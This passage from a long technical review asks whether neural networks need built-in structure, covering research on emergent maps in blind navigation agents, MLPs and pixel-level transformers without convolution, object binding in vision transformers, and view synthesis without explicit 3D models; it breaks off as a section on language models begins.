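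The navigation network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common type of recurrent network that updates an internal state at every step. That state could hold a map that nobody designed, but Partsey and colleagues did not look for one.

### Blind agents

Wijmans and colleagues looked for a map in their agents. To make the search easier, they removed nearly everything else an agent might navigate by. The agents had no camera or sense of touch, so the researchers call them blind. At each step, an agent received the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading relative to the start, its previous action, and a signal that showed when the goal was near. The simulator calculated the position by adding up readings from an ideal motion sensor, so localisation was built in here too.

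The rest of the setup was generic. Each agent was a three-layer LSTM, which the researchers trained for about two billion steps in 483 scanned buildings, rewarding it only for approaching and reaching the goal. In the best-known work on grid cells (neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations), by contrast, researchers trained the networks directly to track their position.

| Navigator | What it receives besides the goal | Success | SPL |
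|---|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | Position and heading | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Wall-following algorithm with an oracle | Position, and the better way round each wall | 100% | 46% |
| Sighted agent, trained on a larger set of buildings | Position, heading and depth images | 94.0% | 83.0% |

The wall-following algorithm is a version of the Bug algorithm, which heads straight for the goal and, when it hits a wall, follows the wall until it can continue. The hardest part is choosing whether to go left or right, so the researchers added an oracle that always picks the better direction. The blind agent took shorter paths than this algorithm, even without an oracle.

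The algorithm succeeds 100% of the time, but it isn't a clean counterexample to the claim that navigation requires a map, because its oracle depends on the true layout. The classic Bug algorithms have no oracle and remember only a few points, yet they provably reach any reachable goal eventually. They show, without a neural network, that a map is unnecessary if the task is simply to arrive, however long it takes. Whether *efficient* navigation needs a map is still an open question, and researchers have no agreed threshold for efficiency.

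The blind agent spends most of its time close to walls, and it has learned to detect collisions although no sensor reports them. If it tries to step forward and its position barely changes, it has hit something. A linear probe on the agent's memory could detect with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten of the memory's 3,072 values were enough for 96% accuracy.

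The agent depends heavily on what it remembers. Wijmans and colleagues varied how many of its most recent observations the trained agent could use. With only the current observation, its success rate was close to 0%. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about a thousand steps, during which the agent travels 89 metres on average.

The near-zero result comes from ablating a network that had learned with its full memory. The appendix has something closer to a leave-out test, in which the researchers trained agents with short memories. Those agents did better than the ablated network with the same memory length, but even a memory of 256 steps, the longest the researchers had the resources to train, did not match an unlimited one. Long memory therefore helps with this task. But a memory need not be a map, since it could also be a log of recent bumps.

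### Moving a memory into another agent

To find out what the memory contained, the researchers adapted a 1973 experiment in which a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. When released, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the person's route.

In the AI version, a blind agent first travels from a start S to a target T. The researchers copy its final memory into a second agent with the same architecture and place that agent at S. They train the second agent in many buildings to reach T using such memories, then test it in buildings that neither agent was trained in. If the memory holds nothing useful about the building, the second agent should do about as well as the first. The second agent's SPL was 85.0%, against the first agent's 62.9%. It did equally well travelling back from T to S.

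The researchers ran two controls, giving the second agent either an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network, with random weights, that they had moved along the first agent's path. The second control tests whether any LSTM that passes through a building ends up with a useful record of it. The untrained network's memory was no better than an empty one, and the trained agent's memory gave an SPL 13 points higher than either.

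Those 13 points are a fairer measure of the memory's value than the 22-point rise from 62.9% to 85.0%, because a second agent with an empty memory must have scored about 72% already. The memory's contents cannot explain the gap between 62.9% and 72%. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because the researchers dropped the 5% of attempts in which the first agent had failed, and those attempts count as zeros in its own 62.9%. Without them, its SPL would be about 66%.

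The second agent did better by skipping the first agent's detours. In a sample of the first agent's paths, 62% included at least one excursion, a stretch that loops back on itself, and the average excursion was about 8 metres long. The first agent's memory records excursions less accurately than the rest of the path, so a copy of that memory already contains less information about the detours.

The second agent also crossed floor that the first had never touched, which a record of the route alone would not explain. But on journeys where the first agent had been inefficient, the second was on average only 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the earlier path, or 0.55 metres on the way back, which is one or two forward steps. An agent that cuts corners along a remembered route would produce much the same distances as one that has a floor plan.

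Biologists have long faced the same ambiguity with insects, because they usually treat an insect's ability to take new shortcuts as the sign of a cognitive map. Cruse and Wehner (2011, *No Need for a Cognitive Map*) built a network that combines path integration (tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements) with separate memories of landmarks. The network never joins these into a map, yet it reproduces ant and bee navigation that others had attributed to a map.

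### Drawing the floor plan from memory

A map decoder gives more direct evidence. Wijmans and colleagues trained another network to draw a floor plan from the blind agent's final memory, marking free and blocked spots within 2.5 metres of where the agent had been. They scored each drawing by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area covered by either. Two areas of equal size that share half their surface would score one third.

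The decoder's drawings had an average overlap of 32.5% when it used the trained agent's memory and 12.5% when it used an untrained network's. So training put information about the layout into the memory, although the average drawing was rough. Some drawings correctly included the far wall of a corridor even though the agent had kept to the near one. The researchers point out that the decoder needs both the memory and its own learned knowledge of what houses usually look like to fill in places the agent never visited.

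Both the transplant and the decoder rely on a further network that researchers trained to extract information from the memory. They show that the memory contains the information and that another agent can navigate by it. It is less certain that the original agent does. The memory ablation shows that the original agent relies on information from hundreds of steps earlier, but that information could be simpler than a layout.

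The paper also uses "map" loosely, for any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. The neuroscientists John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel have a stricter notion of a cognitive map, which requires an animal to reach a goal from any starting place without being told its own position. The blind agents receive their position at every step, so the experiment cannot show that they meet this standard.

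### The sighted agents

Wijmans and colleagues accurately call their result an "existence proof" that mapping can emerge without any predisposition towards it. Calling mapping a "natural solution", as they also do, doesn't imply that every good navigator has a map. Elsewhere they go further, saying that their results explain the success of "map-free" agents in general, because such agents do learn maps. But most of the agents whose success needed explaining had cameras, and when they examined one of those in an appendix, the evidence for a map was mixed.

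The experiments used the depth-camera agent from *DD-PPO*. This agent already takes almost the shortest path, which leaves a second agent no room to improve, so the transplant experiment was impossible and only the map decoder could be used.

| Whose memory | Score | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | Overlap | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Sighted agent | Overlap | 40.1% | 42.9% |
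| Sighted agent | Balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on free spots and on blocked ones, so guessing gives 50%. The trained sighted agent's memory held somewhat more of the layout than an untrained network's when measured by balanced accuracy, and slightly less when measured by overlap. The blind and sighted agents' overlap scores are not comparable because the tests used different buildings. Wijmans and colleagues find no convincing evidence either way.

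They conjecture that a strategy as elaborate as mapping emerges only when the learning problem has no "trivial" solution, because reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) readily produces a trivial solution when one exists. A blind agent has to remember where the walls are, while a sighted one can look for the next doorway and needs to remember much less. They add that sighted agents may keep a sparser record, such as a graph of connected places, and use vision to fill in the details. A decoder trained to draw floor plans could easily miss such a record.

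If the conjecture is right, the blind agents learned maps because they could not see, and navigation itself doesn't require one. Any claim that a map is necessary would then have to specify the navigator's senses as well as its task. It would also mean that the more efficient navigators are the ones without maps. So far, the evidence comes from only one sighted agent and one kind of decoder. A better test would be to train a series of agents with increasingly long-range cameras. If the conjecture holds, the floor plan should become harder to decode as the view improves.

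### Finding a hidden goal with no memory at all

Govoni and Romanczuk (2025) provide the cleanest counterexample, using a simpler task. In *Visuospatial Navigation Without Distance, Prediction, Integration, or Maps*, they trained agents to find an invisible circular patch in a square arena with four distinguishable walls. (An earlier version is the 2024 study *Visuospatial navigation from the bottom-up*.) Each agent is a feedforward network, which computes its output from the current input alone, so it cannot build a map as it explores or track its position by adding up its movements.

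The networks have fewer than 300 parameters. In the basic version, an agent sees along eight rays spread over 144 degrees, and each ray registers only which wall it hits. The network's single output sets how sharply the agent turns, and sharper turns slow it down. An evolutionary procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the time the agent takes to reach the patch.

With this minimal vision, agents developed two ways of finding the patch. Some walk in a straight line until two neighbouring corners appear at particular places in their view, then turn sharply and walk straight again. Govoni and Romanczuk call this "indirect sequential" navigation. Others, which they call "biased diffusive", loop and spin, sampling views in every direction as they drift towards the patch. When the rays also measured distance, a further strategy emerged, "direct pathing", in which the agent goes almost straight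 to the patch from anywhere.

Adding noise to the visual angles disrupts the agents that walk in straight segments, while the looping agents keep working. But the looping agents need 16 rays to perform as well as the others do with eight. Direct pathing is faster than either strategy and close to the theoretical optimum, but it depends on distance information, which an animal would have to get from binocular vision, movement or memory. As the researchers weakened the distance signal, direct pathing became rarer and then vanished.

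These agents show that finding a hidden goal in an open arena does not require a cognitive map. Counting their weights as a map of the arena would mean counting any well-trained reflex as a map of the place where it works. The result does not extend to PointGoal navigation, because the arena and the patch stayed the same throughout training and testing. The current view is enough to determine a good turn in a familiar arena, but the current sensor reading is not enough for a blind agent in an unfamiliar building, where whether to go left or right may depend on what the agent has already bumped into.

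### Probing sighted agents and real robots

Later work on sighted agents has found spatial information in their memories, but mostly about their immediate surroundings or their own path. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) probed agents that navigate to a point or to a named object. They found that the agents encoded which nearby locations were reachable, whether the target was visible, and how far they had come from their start. Masking certain individual neurons greatly changed the agents' behaviour.

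More recently, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, analysed 262 navigation episodes with a real robot. Among other things, they examined how the agent uses its memory to hold elements of the scene's structure. These elements could amount to much less than a map of the building.

We could test whether such a robot needs a lasting map by restricting its memory to the last few seconds, much as Wijmans and colleagues restricted the memory of their blind agents. If the robot still reached most of its goals, it would not need a lasting map for those journeys. If it failed, it might have lost a map or something simpler, such as a record of where it had already been.

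NAVER LABS Europe's *Foundation Models for Robot Navigation* reports evidence from the 262 episodes that the network had learned realistic dynamics for the robot's motion and used them to predict ahead without new observations. The page also shows an end-to-end robot passing a high chair that a conventional map-and-plan robot hit. That example is weak evidence about the value of maps, because the conventional robot's laser scanner covered only one horizontal slice of the room and missed the upper part of the chair.

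Agents in simpler worlds can hold spatial information over longer periods. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) examined foraging agents that had learned without an explicit model of their environment. Linear probes could decode an agent's position relative to a fixed origin from 50 to 100 steps in the past or the future, but could not decode distances relative to the agent better than chance. Wijmans and colleagues, by contrast, could reconstruct where blind PointGoal agents had been 100 steps earlier, but could predict their future positions only over short horizons. The short horizon makes sense in an unfamiliar building, because an agent that could foresee a dead end would not walk into it.

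### "Necessary" in recent navigation studies

Some recent papers use "necessary" or a similar term for findings that do not establish necessity in the sense that a counterexample could refute. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) trained a recurrent agent on randomly generated 10-by-10 mazes, showing it only a 3-by-3 patch at a time. The agent reached the goal in 96% of unseen mazes. When they disturbed the patterns in its internal activity that correlated best with the shapes of its paths, its path length doubled and its success rate halved. They describe this result as "causal necessity".

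This ablation result comes from one trained network, and the patterns may not amount to a map. The researchers chose them because they matched the agent's own paths, so it isn't surprising that disturbing them disrupts the paths. An agent could represent its next few turns without representing the layout of the obstacles in the maze.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a study of simulated drones, trains one network without memory, the structure it calls essential. That network fell short of the required performance, while the study's recurrent network passed every stage of training, up to a setting with ten other aircraft. Probes could read the drone's position and the distance to the nearest intruder from the recurrent network's memory. These results are a good reason to use memory, but the failure of one memoryless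 design doesn't show that memory is essential.

Navigation agents, like the one-layer Othello network, may carry information that they do not use. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) studied models that follow written directions using camera images. It intervened on their inputs and internal activity to see what affected their actions. The paper raises the possibility that a model encodes the information it needs to navigate but fails because it does not use that information when it acts.

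Giving an agent a map can cause the same problem. In *CitySeeker* (2025), vision-language models (models that process images and text together) had to find places in a city that met a need the user had only implied. A global map did not necessarily help them and could distract them from what they saw. *CitySeeker* therefore leaves maps out of its main experiments, and says this forces an agent to build its own internal model of the environment. That doesn't follow, because the agent might just react to what it sees on each street.

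### Where a map might still be needed

PointGoal navigation may be too easy to reveal a need for maps. Each attempt is short, the agent usually receives its position, and it never has to return to a place it saw an hour earlier. Wijmans and colleagues list several of these limits, including memory that lasts only one episode and movement without noise. They also doubt whether a result from houses would carry over to a drone in a large forest.

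Engineers who work on longer routes have started to put some of the spatial structure back. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies efficient spatial mapping as a particular difficulty for end-to-end learning, because the network has to learn how successive views fit together. The paper adds spatial structure to a recurrent memory, so its system is "mapless" only in the sense that it has no explicit map module.

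The hardest recent test for mapless agents is *ForagerSim* (2026), a simulated environment with tasks meant to "truly require map-like memory and online planning". *ForagerSim* tested two learned agents, only one of which learns a model of its environment. Both made some progress in simple worlds but broke down when the layout became more complex or they had to alternate between two goals. A conventional robotics system performed well on the complex layouts but had trouble when the world changed or the rewards were unevenly spread.

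So an engineered system is sufficient for these layouts as long as the world stays static, but two learned agents at one level of training were not. Learned agents were in a similar position on PointGoal navigation in 2019, before researchers trained them for 500 times as long. More training may or may not be enough this time. Showing that the *ForagerSim* tasks require a map would need an argument that covers every possible agent. Theorems about world models are attempts at such an argument.

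## Leaving visual structure out: locality, shared weights and objects

Leaving out built-in structure is a more precise test in vision than in navigation, where people disagree about what counts as a map. A convolutional layer has two definite built-in structures, local connections and shared weights, and researchers can remove them one at a time.

### What convolution builds in

A convolutional layer slides a small filter over an image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) write this out as a matrix. Take an image two pixels high and three wide, and a 2×2 filter with weights p and q in its top row and r and s in its bottom row. The filter fits in two places, so the layer has two outputs. It computes them by multiplying the six pixel values, read row by row, by

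$$\begin{pmatrix} p & q & 0 & r & s & 0 \\ 0 & p & q & 0 & r & s \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of the matrix produces one output. The zeros make the connections local, so each output depends only on the pixels inside its window. The weights are shared because both rows contain the same four numbers. A fully connected layer of the same size would have twelve independent weights. It could learn this matrix, but nothing in its design favours this matrix over others.

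Locality reflects the assumption that neighbouring pixels are more closely related than distant ones. Weight sharing reflects the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, and it makes the layer equivariant to shifts of the image.

A vision transformer (ViT) assumes less. It cuts the image into square patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a token (a list of numbers). Attention then lets each token use information from any other, however distant. But Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches* that a ViT still applies the same weights to every patch and still has some locality. The pixels of a patch enter the network together, while information from the rest of the image arrives only through attention. Many ViTs also mark each patch's position with a code made of sine and cosine waves, which gives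 neighbouring patches similar codes.

### Treating every pixel as a token

Nguyen and colleagues removed both sources of locality by making every pixel its own token and giving each position a code that started as random numbers and changed during training. The network therefore starts with no information about which pixels are neighbours, and it would learn just as well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. They compared this network with ViTs of the same size that used 2×2 patches.

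| Task | Measure | 2×2 patches | Single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photos, 100 classes) | Accuracy | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), shrunk to 28×28 | Accuracy | 75.6% | 76.9% |
| Recognising 102 kinds of flower | Accuracy | 45.8% | 46.3% |
| Estimating depth from one photo | Error (lower is better) | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Generating images | FID, a distance from real images (lower is better) | 4.16 | 4.05 |

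The pixel version did better on every task, so locality does not have to be built in for these tasks at these image sizes. Single pixels give four times as many tokens as 2×2 patches, so attention compares sixteen times as many pairs. This extra computation may account for the improvement, so the comparison doesn't show that locality is harmful.

The computation required is also why the images were so small. A standard 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels but only 196 patches of the usual size, so treating each pixel as a token would mean comparing about 65,000 times as many pairs. The best pixel model reached 76.9% on shrunken ImageNet images, well below the 82.8% that an ordinary medium-sized ViT reached at full resolution. When Nguyen and colleagues fixed the number of tokens and shrank the image until each pixel could have its own token, the pixel version did worst, because so little of the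 image was left. They accept that patches are a useful way to trade some accuracy for efficiency.

Locality could also have entered when the images were shrunk, since the usual method blends neighbouring pixels. To check this, the researchers shrank the images by copying single pixels from the originals instead. The pixel model's accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 75.6%, while the patch model's fell from 75.7% to 70.5%. The image-generation result is less clear-cut because the network worked on images that a separate convolutional network had already compressed, so each of its "pixels" summarised an area of about 8×8 real ones.

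The pixel model learned some locality through training. In its early layers, attention often concentrated on small groups of pixels, but some of those groups were far from the pixel the network was processing, which a convolutional filter does not allow.

The pixel model still has shared weights, and another experiment suggests that these matter more. Nguyen and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, then cut the images into ordinary 16×16 patches. Swapping 10,000 pairs, about 40% of the pixels, lowered ImageNet accuracy from 82.8% to 80.5%, and swapping nearly all of the pixels lowered it to 57.6%. Removing the position codes lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

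They suggest that scrambling damages weight sharing as well as locality. In a normal image, the same weights can detect an edge in any patch, because every patch has the same layout. In a scrambled image, each patch contains a different arrangement of scattered pixels, so the same weights no longer pick out the same pattern. A token with only one pixel has no internal layout to scramble. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it only as a hypothesis. The scrambled model's 57.6% accuracy on a thousand classes is also still far better than guessing. They conclude that removing both kinds of structure is "not yet feasible".

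### Removing shared weights as well

Bachmann and colleagues had already tried to remove both locality and shared weights. They used a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the plainest kind of neural network, in which every unit in the first layer has its own weight for every pixel of the image. They added a few generic components that make deep networks easier to train, but nothing specific to vision.

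| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, from scratch, no augmentation | 58.1% | 30.5% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| MLP, from scratch, with augmentation | 75.4% | 50.4% | 31.2% | 31.7% |
| Larger MLP, pre-trained on 12 million images | 94.2% | 80.0% | 69.9% | 43.3% |
| The same, averaging over 100 crops of each test image | 95.5% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 51.5% |
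| ResNet18 (convolutional), from scratch | 93.2% | 75.6% | 68.9% | 69.7% |

After pre-training on 12 million labelled images, the MLP matched a small convolutional network on three of the four datasets, but the convolutional network had no pre-training. CIFAR-100 contains only 60,000 images, so the MLP needed about 200 times as much data to catch up. This fits with proofs that convolution can reduce the number of examples a network needs. On ImageNet, the MLP was still 18 points behind the ResNet even with the averaged crops, although part of that gap may come from resolution, because only the MLP's images were shrunk to 64×64.

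So convolution doesn't have to be built in for the easier datasets, but whether ImageNet needs it is still open. These experiments ran on a single graphics card, and the error was still falling predictably as computation grew. It fell roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but only as the 0.35 power of the number of examples, so data was the main limit. With 100 times the computation, the best choice for an MLP is a network about 5 times larger and a dataset about 20 times larger. For a transformer, both would grow about tenfold.

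Unlike the pixel transformer, the MLP needs little computation. It processes an image in about 67 million operations, while a ViT of roughly similar size with 4×4 patches needs 23 billion. Computation was the obstacle when only locality was removed, but data became the obstacle when weight sharing was removed too.

Averaging over crops raised the MLP's ImageNet accuracy by 8 points, probably because many ImageNet objects are off-centre and a network without shared weights has to learn each object separately in each position. Data augmentation supplies some of the same knowledge during training. Random crops and flips teach the network that moving or mirroring an object doesn't change what it is, and the researchers also blended pairs of training images. Without augmentation, an MLP pre-trained on all 12 million images reached 69.9% on CIFAR-10, worse than the 75.4% of a network trained only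 on CIFAR-10 with augmentation. The training procedure therefore contained a good deal of knowledge about images, even though the MLP's architecture had no visual structure.

### When local filters come back

Bachmann and colleagues also looked at the first-layer weights of their trained MLPs. With augmentation, the weights became more local as the training set grew, each unit responding mostly to one area of the image. Without augmentation, they stayed almost structureless even after 12 million images.

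Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, asked what it is about the data that makes local filters form. They trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden neurons on artificial images, in which patches of light and dark were either small or large, and the network had to say which. It was right more than 98% of the time. They measured how local each neuron's weights had become with the inverse participation ratio:

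$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}$$

A neuron that responds to a single pixel scores 1 for locality, and one that weighs 100 pixels equally scores 0.01. About half the neurons became local, and the other half formed wave patterns that covered the whole image. In larger networks, the local filters together covered the image and had nearly the same shape at every position. A convolutional network trained on the same task learned similar filters. The fully connected network therefore developed both locality and something close to weight sharing.

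The researchers then replaced the images with control images that had the same correlations between every pair of pixels. The control images' pixel values followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), which made the edges blurry. The network did only slightly worse, but all its neurons learned waves instead of local filters.

In Gaussian data centred on zero, the pairwise correlations determine everything else about the images. In these images the correlations were also the same everywhere, so they gave a neuron no reason to settle in one place, and the patterns that fit them best were waves across the whole image. A sharp edge is a relation among many pixels at once that pairwise correlations do not capture. Ingrosso and Goldt separated the two influences in a simplified model with one neuron. Leaving aside the averaging over the two classes, its weights w change during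 training according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = a\,Cw + b\,\Delta T(w, w, w)$$

C contains the pairwise correlations. ΔT contains the relations among four pixels that the pairwise correlations don't explain, and it is zero for Gaussian data. The coefficients a and b depend on the details of the neuron. When the researchers removed the second term, the weights never became local, however sharp the edges were.

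Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) found in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* that non-Gaussian data is not enough by itself to make a neuron local. They derived an equation for the early training of a single neuron, and this equation depends on the distribution of individual pixel values. If most pixels are near one of two extremes, such as black and white, weights that are already large in some area grow faster than the rest, and the neuron becomes local. If most pixels are close to average and a few are extreme, large weights no longer grow faster, and the neuron learns a wave.

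The usual measure of this difference is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian distribution and −2, its minimum, when a pixel takes only two values equally often. In a network with ten neurons, data with an excess kurtosis of −0.93 produced local filters and data with 3.28 produced waves. Lufkin and colleagues also proved that a family of distributions, some of them very far from Gaussian, makes a single neuron learn waves. Their equation often predicted where the filter would form, and its peak matched the simulated one exactly in 26 of 28 runs.

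Neither study used photographs. Ingrosso and Goldt acknowledge that fully connected networks do not develop convolutional structure by themselves when they learn ordinary image classification, and that earlier researchers obtained it only with special techniques such as pruning weights. The local filters in the large MLPs are a partial exception, but they depended on augmentation. The results on artificial images show that a network can develop this structure without having it built in, but not that the network needs the structure. On the Gaussian images, the network did nearly as well with waves alone.

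### Objects

Recognising a scene may also require grouping its parts into objects. If a photo contains two zebras, a network can label every relevant patch "zebra" without identifying which legs go with which head. Cognitive scientists call this grouping "object binding", and some have doubted that an ordinary transformer can do it.

Slot Attention, a 2020 method by Francesco Locatello and colleagues, builds the grouping in. The designer gives the network a few slots, each a vector meant to hold one object. Every patch divides its attention among the slots, so the slots compete for patches. Each slot then updates from the patches it won, and the competition repeats for a few rounds. Typically the network has to reconstruct the image from the slots alone, which encourages each slot to describe one coherent thing.

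Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for binding in networks without slots. They trained a probe to take the internal activity for two patches, x and y, and judge whether the patches belonged to the same object. The most successful probe had the form

$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma(x^\top W y + b)$$

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets W and b. This probe multiplies features of one patch by features of the other, which is also how attention compares tokens. A linear probe did much worse.

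| Model | What it learned to do | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Give matching descriptions of different views of an image | 90.2% |
| Supervised ViT | Name the main object | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Fill in missing patches | 76.3% |
| No model: always answer "different" | | 72.6% |

All four models are vision transformers, so if the architecture alone produced binding, MAE (the masked autoencoder) should show it too. Li and colleagues infer that binding comes from the training objective. Two crops of the same photo often contain the same object, so a network trained to describe both crops alike benefits from representing whole objects. A network trained to fill in missing patches can often do so using only nearby colours and textures. The four models also learned from different data, which weakens the inference. The supervised ViT and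 MAE are probably the fairest comparison, since both learned from ImageNet images, and they still differ by 8 points.

The researchers then used the probe to isolate the part of each patch's activity in DINOv2 that carried the binding signal, and shuffled that part among the patches of an image. They retrained the final stage of the system, which outlines objects, and scored its outlines by their overlap with the true ones. The score for separating individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the score for labelling regions by category fell from 44.1% to 39.2%. DINOv2's own training error also rose. Giving every patch of an object that object's average signal raised the score for individual objects to 37.0%.

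Yet Li and colleagues state that they have not established a causal link between object binding and performance on later tasks. This is consistent with the ablation, which shows that disturbing this part of the activity worsens the outlines, but not that the loss of binding is the cause. The same part may also carry information about position or texture, and the researchers say they assumed a clean split between binding and other features. Shuffling an equally large but unrelated part of the activity would help to tell the explanations apart. The ablation also tested only the outlining of objects, which is close to binding itself, so it provides little evidence about whether a network needs binding for anything else.

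*I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) traced part of the binding signal to attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that respond when an outline continues smoothly from one patch to the next. Removing the five most sensitive heads before the probed layer often weakened the signal, more so for intact shapes than for scrambled ones. This is causal evidence about how the networks build the signal, but it doesn't show what they use it for.

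### How much of the signal is about objects

Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well just by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the signal changes with the distance d between patches and found that it fits

$$P(\text{same object} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

In DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2, the probe's average probability that two patches of one object belong together fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart, which slightly favours "different". As a result, the probe's accuracy on same-object pairs was 97.5% for objects of two to four patches but only 61.6% for the largest objects. CLIP showed the same decline. In MAE the signal was barely above chance.

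The constant c means some of the signal survives at any distance, but Singal finds that this part reflects an object's class more than its individual identity. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. He does not settle what causes the decline, but lists several candidates, including how the networks encode position.

A stricter test removes both distance and class as clues. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) compared pairs of patches from one object with pairs from two objects of the same category, in the same image and with exactly the same spacing. The scores are AUC values for telling the two kinds of pairs apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before the spacing was matched, distance alone scored 0.79. With matched spacing, the similarity of the patches' internal activations scored only 0.55 to 0.63 across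 eight pre-trained ViTs. Attention's comparisons between patches scored higher, at 0.62 to 0.81 for the best head in each model.

In those heads, patches of one object tend to draw information from the same region of the image, the object's "attention address". When the researchers pasted identical copies of a zebra into a photo, each copy had its own address, and moving one copy moved its address too. In DINOv2 and most of the other models tested, editing the part of the computation that sets the address redirected the head's attention to another object. So these networks do distinguish individuals, but less well than the 90.2% implies, and much of the information is in the attention computation, which the original probe did not use.

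In MAE, one of the eight models, attention separates individuals better than patch activity does, so earlier probes may have missed what binding the model has. Those probes found almost no binding signal in its patches. Because MAE is also a strong starting point for image classification, it had looked like a possible counterexample to the claim that a good vision network must have object binding. As with the Othello network, the result depended on where and how researchers looked.

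A network can acquire some ability to separate objects without built-in slots. Whether it needs that ability for tasks such as recognition is still unknown. Researchers could test this by training a ViT to discourage binding, as they have done with units that respond to a single class of image.

### New views of a scene

The boldest attempt to leave out visual structure concerns three-dimensional space. In novel view synthesis, a system receives a few photographs of a scene and must produce an image of it from a new camera position. Most earlier systems built a 3D model of the scene, such as a cloud of soft coloured blobs called 3D Gaussians, and rendered it with a fixed formula.

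*LVSM* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removes the 3D model and the formula. Its transformer receives patches of the photographs and the requested camera position, and outputs the colours of the new image directly. The encoder-decoder version first compresses the photographs into a fixed set of learned tokens, which it can reuse for many views. The decoder-only version produces the new image from the photographs without this step. The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, and a gain of 3 decibels means about half the squared error.

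| System | Built-in 3D model | PSNR on video clips of buildings |
|---|---|---|
| MVSplat | Yes | 26.39 |
| GS-LRM | Yes | 28.10 |
| LVSM, encoder-decoder | No | 28.58 |
| LVSM, decoder-only | No | 29.67 |

GS-LRM is the most informative comparison, because it is also a large transformer but has to output 3D Gaussians. The decoder-only LVSM had about 30% less squared error than GS-LRM on these clips and about half the error on one collection of single objects. The encoder-decoder version had weaker results and did worse than GS-LRM on another collection of objects. Computing power doesn't explain the advantage, because a smaller decoder-only LVSM trained on two graphics cards for a week scored 28.56, slightly above GS-LRM with 64 cards.

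This task therefore does not require a built-in explicit 3D model. But LVSM still has some built-in geometry. It receives the exact position and direction of every camera and the line of sight for every pixel. As with the navigation agents that always had access to their position, much of the spatial problem is solved for it in advance. LVSM may also have learned a 3D representation. Jin and colleagues note that it often works from a single photograph and take this as a sign that it understands depth, but its output alone cannot show whether it has such a representation.

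*RayZer* (2025) went further by training on unlabelled images, without camera positions. It predicts the cameras itself and matches or beats systems that receive the true positions. A small probe could read camera positions from its internal tokens. Its designers still built in the idea of a camera by having the network estimate one for each image before reconstructing the scene.

High-quality images do not prove that such a network has learned 3D structure. *E-RayZer* (2025) argues that RayZer relies partly on interpolating between video frames, citing its imperfect camera estimates. Interpolation is good enough for producing new views but less useful for learning about 3D space for other tasks, so *E-RayZer* puts explicit 3D Gaussians back in. If this is right, view synthesis does not require a fully 3D representation of the scene, even a learned one, at least when the new view is close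 to the old ones.

Jin and colleagues had also concluded that the compressed scene representation in their encoder-decoder version limited its performance. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling View Synthesis Transformers*, attribute such results to poor design choices and comparisons at unequal training computation. Their encoder-decoder, SVSM, improved with computation as fast as decoder-only models and beat the previous best results with much less training. Like LVSM, it has no explicit 3D geometry, so this correction is consistent with the main LVSM result, but it undermines the more general idea that removing each further piece of structure improves performance.

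Researchers are still exploring both directions. *LVSPM* (2026) extends LVSM to estimate camera positions as well as produce views, and trains from scratch on images and camera positions without detailed 3D labels. *LagerNVS* (2026) starts from a network pre-trained on 3D tasks. It scores 31.39 decibels against SVSM's 30.01, and does better than LVSM where the photographs barely overlap or contain repeated patterns, which make it hard to match points between images. The lead over SVSM comes from a larger network as well as the 3D pre-training, so it doesn't show how much the pre-training contributed. Training the larger network without the pre-training would separate the two effects.

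## Leaving grammar and word order out: language models

An ordinary language model has no grammar component to remove. It learns from text alone, so if it contains anything like a parse tree, the tree came from training. To find out whether the model has learned grammar, researchers test it on new sentences where a grammatical rule and a simpler rule give different results, though both fit its training text. For comparison, some researchers have also trained networks with parse trees built in.

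### Two rules that fit the same examples

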